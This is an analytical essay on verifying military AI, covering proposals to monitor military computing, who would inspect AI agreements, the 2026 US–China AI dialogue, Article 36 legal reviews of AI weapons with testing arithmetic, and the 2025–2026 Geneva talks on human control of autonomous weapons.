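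Their plan depends on a hypothesis they describe as untested, that computing power is more closely related to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally. They call for experiments on autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. The relationship is plausible for planning, where an army may want the largest language model it can get. It looks doubtful for weapons that recognise vehicles, because a small model that fits on a drone may be enough.

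More computing could also reduce some risks. A larger model for detecting vehicles may mistake fewer tractors for armoured cars, so a limit on computing might make an army's weapons both less capable and more dangerous to civilians. An experiment would have to measure capability and error separately, and Fujimoto and Benz do not say which effect they expect to be larger.

Some evidence in their own paper seems to weaken the hypothesis. They describe war-game simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, all tended to escalate conflicts. In a later study of 12 newer models, better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic behaviour. If large and small models both escalate, a limit on computing power would not remove the danger. But these were general models playing roles in a simulation, so the results are weak evidence about systems that armies have trained and tested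 for a particular job.

The plan also seems to require inspectors to know which computing is military before they start monitoring it. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as systems that a country's military institutions develop, operate or use. That definition is clear for a laboratory on an army base but much less clear for a contractor that trains a targeting model for two weeks on rented chips, which a film studio then uses. To find the contractor's job, inspectors would have to monitor the commercial data centre as well, which would raise the objections the plan was supposed to avoid. If they monitored only declared military sites, an army could evade the limit by moving its work to a civilian one.

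India's separation plan kept the weapons sites closed. Fujimoto and Benz would roughly do the reverse, asking armies to reveal activity at the sites they most want to protect. They admit that getting every leading military power to agree looks like "an insurmountable hurdle" at present, and that verification is likely to be even harder for military AI than for biological weapons. They still argue that researchers should develop the tools now, in case governments later want them. That is a good reason to do the research, including research on the hypothesis itself, but it does not give inspectors a way to recognise military computing today.

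### When better monitoring makes access harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that new technology could worsen the conflict between detection and secrecy in the case of AI, even though it might be expected to let inspectors learn more from less access. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow it to be monitored. The aim is for the two countries to warn each other, so neither would have to stop developing AI.

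He describes a feedback loop. To prove that it has kept to the agreement, a state shares figures on how heavily it uses its chips. Its rival uses AI to combine the figures with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers, and works out when the next model will be ready or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing in a crisis. Fearing this, the first state shares less. The rival is then less sure that the first state isn't cheating, and its politicians demand more intrusive checks, which the first state fears even more. The rival can also store the figures and analyse them later with better software, so the first state has to consider what they might reveal in several years.

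Technical evidence alone can't settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed from what seismographs could detect. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed such inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, in which opponents of an agreement present every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it.

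In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis lowers both the minimum access that a monitor needs and the maximum that the other side can tolerate. Daley shows how the maximum could fall faster than the minimum, but his article contains no measurements to show that it will. The outcome probably depends on what the inspectors collect.

Under his remedy, which he calls filterability, inspectors would receive the answer to the question in the agreement and as little else as possible. The inspected state could check for itself what they had collected, kept and passed on. For example, a sealed device might read the power, network and chip records and report only that no undeclared run had exceeded the limit.

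Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors choose the questions. If they may ask whether the number of chips in use is above any figure they name, they can halve the range each time and find the exact number out of 100,000 with 17 questions. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors ask them. Daley wants independent teams to test for this kind of leakage. He cites a method for reducing disclosure that worked on six limited tasks, but says nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. He also accepts that no device can control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

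Filterability suits the agreement Daley has in mind, because a state can disclose the size of a training run without handing over the model. It is less suited to verifying peaceful use, because a filter can hide unrelated secrets but not a secret that is the answer to the inspectors' question. If inspectors ask whether a data centre does military work, a "yes" already reveals a secret, and the state then has to explain the work to show that it is permitted. Under the proposal to monitor military sites, the army may want to hide the amount of computing itself.

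Daley's bargain also requires both countries to want warning. If the leading country expects a short advantage in AI to become permanent, it has little reason to tell its rival what it is training.

### Who would do the inspecting

Two teams at a research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre used a data set of 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015 to study who carried out the checks in past treaties. When a treaty had only two parties, they inspected each other in about 95 per cent of cases. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives the example of the 30 American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. The same paper reports that treaties with more parties used institutional inspectors, from a new or existing organisation, 47 per cent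 of the time.

They therefore propose a new international organisation for AI. It would mainly work by continuously monitoring electricity grids, chip exports, cloud services and data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely, and others when monitoring revealed something unusual or a member state asked.

The Uppsala team's most original idea is that an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without one government having to accuse another. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections require such an accusation, and the team argues that states are especially unlikely to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

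This would remove one political obstacle but create another, because the members would have to agree on what counts as unusual. False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would trigger about 520 needless inspections a year. The chemical weapons organisation has roughly 100 inspectors for all its work. Recruiting more would be expensive. The team estimates that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

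In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) drew a more cautious conclusion from the same data. They found that international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, though they ran only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. They recommend starting with governments that oversee AI laboratories directly, while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate later. This order is probably more realistic, but the data provide little support for the first step. The two-party treaties were between states, whereas a government that inspects its own country's laboratory gives a rival no independent evidence.

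The two teams' data show what governments agreed to, which helps in judging what they might accept again, but neither team claims that the data show which inspectors were best at catching cheats. An automatic trigger would respond to the amount or pattern of computing, so inspectors who arrived at the data centre would still have to work out whether the computing had a military purpose.

### The US–China dialogue

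China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to any such agreement, held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, and neither quotation mentions verification. Both refer to exchanging views on risks and benefits and to another meeting by or in November. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date for the AI incident channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what information each side would share. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes the consultant Paul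 Triolo, who says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. A channel like this helps if both sides want to prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives neither side a way to discover an incident that the other hides.

Chip controls have already damaged one attempt at talks. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side quickly turned the discussion to American export restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, says that China naturally views American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". If the United States offered its export-tracking technology as a tool for mutual inspection, China would have an obvious reason to distrust it.

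In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Sharing methods could be a modest first step towards the joint technical tests Daley recommends, but it would not let either country inspect the other's models. On 19 November President Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails US Economic Boom, Rejects Global AI Curbs*.

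Trump and Xi met in the same city that day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither account describes a way to check compliance. Counting chips would not show whether the promise was being kept, because a data centre can run the same targeting software whether or not a person approves each decision.

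## Legal reviews of weapons that use AI

Under international law, each government judges whether its new weapons are lawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty is one of the few in the law of armed conflict that apply in peacetime.

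### The steps of a review

Each government decides who carries out its reviews. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a government may set up a standing committee, convene one when needed, or give the job to a single defence official. Even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could do it, but Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, because a commander in the field can't easily question the engineers and may not know all the law that applies. The reviewers don't need to be engineers, but they have to understand the test results and how the developer trained the system. If a private company built the system, they may need its help.

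Reviewers first have to decide whether Article 36 covers the item, and the treaty does not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". Lawyers generally take a weapon to be something that can carry out an attack, meaning an act of violence against an adversary. In practice, states include the rest of the weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, say that reviewers of a missile system must consider a targeting sensor installed as part of it. A means of warfare is equipment, other than a weapon, that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons or equipment, such as attacking with swarms of drones, rather than a particular unit's tactics.

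The duty to review weapons under Article 36 applies at several stages. A light review is enough while a state is only studying an idea, but developing the weapon usually requires a more thorough one. A state that buys a finished weapon must do its own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another government's finding. It must also review the weapon before putting it into service, though this review can be brief if the earlier work was sound. If a state is developing surveillance software for its police, the duty begins once the state decides that the software would be useful in war. Article 36 therefore takes effect at roughly the point where the EU's AI Act stops applying, but neither law requires the civilian authority to pass its files to the military reviewers.

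Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, not by every possible misuse. They check whether any treaty or customary law specifically bans or restricts it. If none does, they apply general rules, such as the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They must consider all the international law that binds their state, including human-rights and environmental law. Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must treat the Martens Clause as a separate rule. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. As a separate rule, it could severely restrict weapons that choose human targets. Buchan thinks state practice supports using it only as a guide to interpreting other rules.

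Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions, because whether an attack is proportionate depends on circumstances they cannot know during the review. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in conditions where it is accurate. Australia's official guide lets reviewers find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations".

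If the state finds that no conditions would make the weapon lawful, it may not deploy the weapon. Article 36 sets out no further procedure. The state does not have to publish the finding or tell anyone else, and it may redesign the weapon and review it again.

### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to Additional Protocol I. They would still have to conduct reviews if Article 36 reflected customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow and accept as legal duties. The United States says Article 36 does not reflect customary law, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel calls reviews the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty.

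The large number of parties supports the argument that the duty is customary law, as does an earlier version of the duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But few states seem to do what the treaty requires. Fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. Even if all of them were parties, they would be less than 12 per cent of the treaty's members, though others may conduct reviews without saying so. It is also hard to tell whether a party reviews its weapons because of custom or the treaty. The practice of states outside the treaty therefore matters more than their number suggests, and the American position counts heavily against a customary rule.

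The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also argues that all states must review new weapons as part of their duty under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. Buchan agrees that states must do some kind of review before a weapon reaches the battlefield. But this duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36, because it would not cover early research or other branches of international law. This reading seems persuasive, since a government can hardly ensure that its army uses a weapon lawfully if nobody has checked what the weapon does.

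### A program that changes

Suppose an army wants to buy software that marks armoured vehicles in pictures from surveillance aircraft. Analysts will check the marks and pass the vehicles' locations to the artillery. The army's reviewers repeat the company's tests over summer farmland and approve the purchase on condition that the army uses the software only in similar landscapes and that an analyst confirms each mark from a second source.

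A year later, the company retrains the software on winter pictures. Buchan would treat a modified weapon as new, and so subject to review, if the change is material. He gives the example of defensive cyber software that watches an army's own networks, which needs a new review if the army modifies it to pursue attackers into their networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel does not require one. Retraining is harder to classify, because nobody knows whether the change is material until someone has tested the new version. It may be better at recognising tanks in snow but worse at telling a muddy tractor from an armoured car. The army should so repeat the tests after any retraining and let the reviewers decide from the results how much of the legal review to redo. British policy appears stricter than Buchan's test, because Britain promises further review after any change in a system's use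 or capability.

The army then connects the software to an attack drone, so that the marks go to a guidance system instead of an analyst. This calls for a new review even if the weights have not changed, because the software is now an integral part of a weapon and the analyst required by the first approval is no longer involved. In a state that reviews only weapons and weapon systems, such as the United States, lawyers might not have examined the software before this point.

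| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter casing | No | The drone attacks in the same way |
| Security patch | Probably not | Repeat tests should confirm that the outputs are the same |
| Retraining on new pictures | Depends on repeat tests | The software may make different mistakes |
| Use in a new region or season | Yes, unless the first review covered it | The expected use has changed |
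| Connection to an attack drone | Yes | The software now directs a weapon |
| New legal obligation | Yes | The standard has changed |

The first and last rows follow Buchan's examples, and the others apply his test to this case.

### Software that keeps learning

Some AI systems can keep learning after an army deploys them, so a review done before deployment may describe a version that no longer exists. Australia plans to keep reviewing autonomous weapons from the first idea through active service. Buchan rejects continuous review and would repeat a review only after a material change.

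His approach is less of a burden, but small changes can add up. If each weekly update altered the software's answer for 0.2 per cent of test pictures, reviewers might reasonably call every update minor. After a year, the software could be giving different answers for as many as 10 per cent of the pictures. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one they approved instead of the previous week's. Forbidding learning in the field would be simpler still, because engineers would then retrain the software at a base and test it before sending it out.

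Armies already deal with changing software in cyber operations. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, 2025) uses reviews of cyber weapons as a guide to which AI tools deserve scrutiny and when a tool that learns should be reviewed again. Operators often adapt a cyber tool to one particular network, sometimes shortly before they use it. Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought that advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review. Such advice would be fast enough to keep up with AI updates, but the adviser would probably have no way to test the new version.

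Some states consider a cyber operation that deletes data or disables a network an attack even if it causes no physical damage, which makes the software used a weapon. They judge software by its effect rather than its type. The same approach would require a legal review of an ordinary image classifier once its output could direct an attack.

### How many tests are enough

Reviewers need to know how often a system fails, and it takes many tests to show that failures are rare. The number of tests needed is calculated in the same way as the sample size for random checks on chips, with failures in place of missing chips.

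Suppose the reviewers want to be 95 per cent confident that the software mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for armoured ones. They need enough trials without an error that a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of matching that result. Solving 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of trials, gives about 3,000. If the software makes one error, they need about 4,700 trials, and if it makes two, they need about 6,300.

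This test is also hard for good systems to pass. Software that fails an average of once in 2,000 trials, half the rate the standard allows, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. A drone that films a tractor for a minute produces hundreds of nearly identical pictures, and software that gets one right will probably get them all right. If 3,000 pictures come from only 30 flights, and each flight succeeds or fails as a whole, the army has only 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent.

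Tests also have to match the conditions of use. If only 60 of 3,000 independent trials took place in snow, and none failed, those 60 would rule out only failure rates above about 5 per cent in snow. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 separately for summer, winter, dusk, rain and smoke would take about 15,000 trials without a failure.

An update may invalidate all of these results, because they apply only to the version that the army tested and retraining can alter any of the weights. With monthly updates, repeating just the basic test would take 36,000 trials a year. Rerunning the system on stored pictures is easy, but once the developer has used those pictures to correct mistakes, a good score on them is weak evidence of how the system will perform on new ones. The army would need a supply of test pictures that the developer had never seen.

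Reviewers cannot tell from a failure rate alone, even a reliable one, whether an attack would be lawful. Suppose the software marks every armoured vehicle as a target, along with 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles. At a front where half the vehicles are armoured, about one mark in 1,000 is wrong. On a road with 200 civilian vehicles for every armoured one, about one mark in six is wrong. Reviewers could approve the software for the front and forbid its use on the road, but only if they knew roughly what traffic to expect in each place.

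Buchan worries that without a technical explanation, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement". Enough independent trials can rule out statistical luck, but the more serious danger is that the battlefield differs from the test range, sometimes because the enemy has changed it. Buchan describes altering a school bus so that an AI system mistakes it for a military transport. Testing the system on a random sample of ordinary buses would not reveal that weakness. He would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they could not, the reviewers might limit the system to defence or stable surroundings, or require direct human control.

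### Software that only advises

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems, such as the vehicle software before the army connected it to a drone. Buchan thinks it covers those that help identify targets, including Israel's Gospel and Lavender. He reasons that they count as means of warfare because they directly affect a force's ability to attack, even though people make the final decisions. He also cites the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who argues that such systems are at least methods of warfare and so would still need review.

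However, lawyers once treated "means" as almost a synonym for weapons, and American policy still requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. An officer who receives a recommendation also has a separate duty to verify the target. A duty to review anything that influenced the decision to attack would be as hard to limit as a ban on any AI that informs an attack. Buchan tries to limit it by excluding software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate, but this distinction is hard to maintain because artillery crews also use maps to decide where to fire.

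The case for review seems strongest when software names or ranks particular targets, because a mistake the officer misses can lead to an attack. A general language model like ChatBIT, built to answer commanders' questions, is harder to review because it has no single expected use. Reviewers could approve it for summarising reports and forbid using it to propose targets, but an officer could still ask it for a target.

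### Testing and buying in a hurry

In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software meets its specification, but such proofs are hard to apply to AI. Armies therefore depend on simulations and field trials, which show only some of the ways a system might fail. As a result, Human Rights Watch says, both legal reviews and decisions in battle are based on inadequate information. It also warns that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

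Outsiders can't easily confirm how widespread the problem is, because governments rarely release their reviews or the test results behind them. The argument about partial testing is still sound, and the arithmetic supports it. Human Rights Watch also rejects fielding a system early and withdrawing it if it performs badly, because people would be harmed in the meantime. It wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and a process for developing common good practice on testing and legal reviews. Armies that already rely on these systems are unlikely to accept the moratorium, but they could take part in the process without giving anything up.

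*Responsible procurement of military AI* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies procurement as the phase in which armies specify how people will work with a system, conduct legal reviews and check its performance. Governments are changing their purchasing rules to obtain AI sooner, and SIPRI wants them to use the same changes to carry out their legal obligations. This is sensible because a buyer has the most influence over a supplier before signing the contract. The army in the example could insist on running its own tests and being told about every update. But if it mainly wanted speed, it might not leave time for thousands of trials.

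### What a review proves to outsiders

Governments mostly conduct reviews in secret and classify the results. Buchan says the secrecy raises doubts about whether states conduct reviews at all, and whether those reviews are rigorous. A few governments have described their procedures. Australia has published a guide, Britain a short account of its practice, and the Netherlands and Switzerland a joint paper. These documents are evidence that review procedures exist, but not that the lawyers ever reject a weapon.

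A rival that read a complete review would learn which rules the lawyers applied, what tests they relied on and what conditions they set. It still would not know whether the army had installed the version they examined or whether commanders observed the conditions. The reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon. A review with strict conditions would be more convincing than an unconditional approval, because it restricts what the army can do. But the conditions would also show an enemy when the weapon performs badly, so they are the part of the review a government most wants to hide.

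### The Geneva texts

Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing a possible agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group of government experts that conducted the talks produced a draft in December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). In nearly the same words as Article 36, the draft recommended that states review autonomous weapons during study, development, acquisition or adoption. It also recommended that they review any change with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects, and that testing include realistic simulations. It encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

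The draft used "should" for all of these measures and described them as additional to states' legal obligations. In March 2026 the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that Article 36 already legally requires reviews, and asked for the measures to become the basis of binding rules.

By July the draft was stricter about testing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's requirements for tests in "realistic and variable" environments and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions. The draft also required traceability and explainability. These provisions would have given reviewers in different countries some common standards, though the ICRC's paper mentions no maximum failure rate.

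The text lost some of this in the final week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the September session, the chairman explains that he replaced vague terms such as "substantially" with "material" and adjusted the wording to allow for states' different obligations. He also removed a controversial paragraph on manufacture and transfer. In the December version, that paragraph told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of armed conflict. States could keep a minimum number for training and countermeasures but had to destroy them afterwards. This paragraph was the closest the text came to specifying what should follow a negative review. Austria and Brazil regretted its removal.

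The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design or development. The final version also narrowed the scope from international law to the law of armed conflict. According to the chairman's later summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report does require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is a looser standard than reliability, which a reviewer can measure.

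The wording on legal reviews became stronger. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must" shortly before the adoption. It then stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews only in line with its own existing obligations, and that it did not accept the text as evidence of customary law. For a state outside Additional Protocol I, "must" may therefore add little. Parties to the protocol still have to review weapons during development and against all applicable law, regardless of what the report leaves out. The two-year extension that governments agreed in November leaves open whether the resulting instrument will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

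### More openness and the objections to it

The easiest step would be for every government to publish its review procedure. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together, and a group of six countries that includes the United States has listed some good practices. Published procedures would help a government that has none to set one up, but would reveal nothing about particular weapons.

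A government could go further by publishing a yearly list of its reviews, giving the date of each, the general type of system and whether the lawyers set conditions. If its army then displayed an autonomous vehicle at a parade and no entry on the list seemed to match it, other states could ask whether that vehicle had been reviewed.

A state could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each approved version with a neutral body, as the owner of a data centre could do with its logs. If investigators later recovered the software from a crashed drone, they could check whether it matched an approved version. A match would not show that the review was good, and a state that updated its software every week would have to deposit a new fingerprint each time. A trusted foreign expert with a security clearance could read a review and judge its quality, but few governments would let a rival's expert do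 so.

States' main objections to openness are security and commercial secrecy. Turkey said that nothing in the September report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The security objection is strong for test results. An enemy who learned that the vehicle software was unreliable in snow could move its tanks in winter, or disguise them to exploit the same weakness. The objection is weaker for a list of reviews, although an enemy might infer from the number of entries how fast a country was developing new weapons. It hardly applies to a description of the review procedure. Most parties to Additional Protocol I are not known to have such a procedure.

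## Human control over weapons and how it could be inspected

Lawyers may approve a weapon on condition that a person confirms each target, or that commanders use it only in certain places. Usually only the soldiers' own side can see whether they follow such conditions during an attack. Governments with policies as different as Austria's and Russia's agree that people should control autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what control consists of and who may check it.

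### What control could require

Suppose a commander sends the converted crop drones to attack armoured vehicles, and the drones choose their targets after launch. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. The commander's control has to come from what she knows before launch, the limits she sets, and what she can still do afterwards.

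The person controlling a weapon first needs to know the weapon and the setting. If the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured car one time in fifty, she should know both that and whether farmers are out harvesting, because either fact is of little use without the other.

Limits on time, area and type of target reduce the harm that a flawed weapon can do. If the drones pass ten tractors an hour, a half-hour mission takes them past five, and the chance that they attack at least one is about 10 per cent. In a full day they would pass 240 and, with the same software, almost certainly attack at least one, as long as they had munitions left. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the expert group in Geneva, listed limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of attacks. It also recommended that a weapon not be able to change its mission significantly without human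 involvement, for example by learning during the flight.

A person who has to approve individual targets also needs time to judge them, which may include checking a second source, asking a colleague or waiting for better information. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have grounds to doubt it, probably gets worse under time pressure. The December draft asked states to reduce this bias but set no minimum time for judging a target.

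The last requirement is that people must be able to stop the attack. A drone that dives from 1 km away at 50 metres a second gives the operator 20 seconds to notice a mistake and send an order, which jamming may block. The draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy or disable themselves. An army could therefore meet this requirement with a timer instead of a radio link. The timer still works under jamming, but it can't stop the attack because a bus has driven into view.

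These requirements can partly replace one another. When a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles, the crew has almost no time to judge each one, but they can restrict the gun to fast objects approaching the ship and switch it off when the danger passes. Using the same gun over a town would call for much more supervision. This is a good reason to avoid one fixed rule for every weapon, although compliance is harder to check without one.

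### Three formulas

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control". The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) to the Geneva group says that nobody can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon without meaningful control over it. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out empty approval, such as a soldier pressing a button every few seconds without looking. But states have never agreed on a definition, so two governments with very different practices can both claim to meet the standard.

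The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that people must exercise enough of both to ensure that a weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The phrase allows the requirement to vary with the setting, such as a ship or a town, and the list of limits made it somewhat more specific. However, the draft said only that states "should" take the measures on the list.

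The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, has published the directive's 2023 text with comments. The directive covers weapons from design to use and does not ban autonomous ones, but developers must have certain types certified as meeting its standards. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) notes that it defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves to the operator. But the directive requires human judgement, not control, and a commander can exercise judgement by deciding to launch a well-tested weapon that then picks its own targets.

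| Formula | Main supporters | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and some states | Excludes approval that is only a formality | When control becomes meaningful |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The December 2025 draft | Links control to lawful effects, with a list of possible limits | Who decides what suits the context |
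| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The United States | Makes designers and commanders responsible before launch | Whether anyone must judge the individual attack |

The formulas differ most over that last point. If the commander confines her drones to four square kilometres for half an hour and can call them back, the American standard would probably allow their use, and the December draft might too. A campaigner would want to know whether the drones could attack people and whether the commander could foresee roughly what they would hit. An inspector could not settle the matter by measurement in any of the three cases.

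In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC proposed two narrower rules. States would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the others to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. By contrast, a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but by the afternoon it is probably carrying civilians again, and a weapon that selected it earlier may not detect the change. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which a weapon could attack people by itself without a serious risk of hitting civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

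These rules would be easier to check than any of the formulas, because a weapon's list of targets either includes people or does not. But software that recognises people is not evidence of a violation. The original crop drone might have marked farm workers to avoid them, and a small change to the program would turn the same marks into targets.

### The report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group first had to say what an autonomous weapon is. In 2017 the American delegation thought a working definition unnecessary, and its paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* proposed identifying characteristics instead. In 2026 the delegation praised the agreed "characterization" as something that had "long eluded us".

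The characterization depends on what a weapon can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function. A drone with one mode that waits for approval and another that does not would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, even if its army promised to use only the first.

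He also explained an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". A weapon may fall outside the characterization if an officer has already picked out the formation it will attack, such as six tanks at a crossroads, but it falls inside if she sends it to attack any tank in the valley and it selects which ones. An inspector would need to see the orders as well as the weapon to tell which case applied.

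The chairman later presented the report to the meeting that prepared the November conference. In the transcript, published by the United Nations as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he lists the report's main parts: the characterization, how the law of armed conflict applies and related prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that the report created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use.

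The December draft included the ICRC's restriction to targets that are military by nature, but this was gone by July. The requirements of predictability, reliability and traceability were dropped in the final week. Brazil complained that the final text did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human control, and Mexico wanted a clearer definition of human control.

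Human Rights Watch says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the report by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The group campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The loss of traceability matters most for inspection, because a state can hardly prove that a person controlled an attack if it has no record of how the attack came about.

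### Two more years

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the report. During the two-year extension, the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

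Support for binding rules had grown during the year. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them members of the convention. Around 100 countries backed binding rules in November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia's objections over procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

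Treaty supporters argue that weapons are advancing faster than diplomacy. Austria also warned that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. Russia considers existing law sufficient and thinks autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that people must control them, but wants each state to choose the form of control. That would make outside inspection almost pointless, because each state would judge itself by its own standard.

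The American position is less closed. At the September meeting the United States asked for a mandate of several years, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law to these weapons. It described the exchanges as a way to build confidence and transparency. Diplomats quoted by The Guardian accused the Russians of obstruction but said the Americans looked for a compromise in November (Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary).

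Singapore raised a more practical objection to a quick treaty, arguing that rules would hardly be effective if the leading makers of autonomous weapons refused to join. The objection is strong on inspection, because a treaty gives no access to the weapons of a state outside it. It is weaker as a reason to wait, because a treaty among willing states could still define human control and test ways of checking it. States agreed the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention.

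The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for them in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was "still open".

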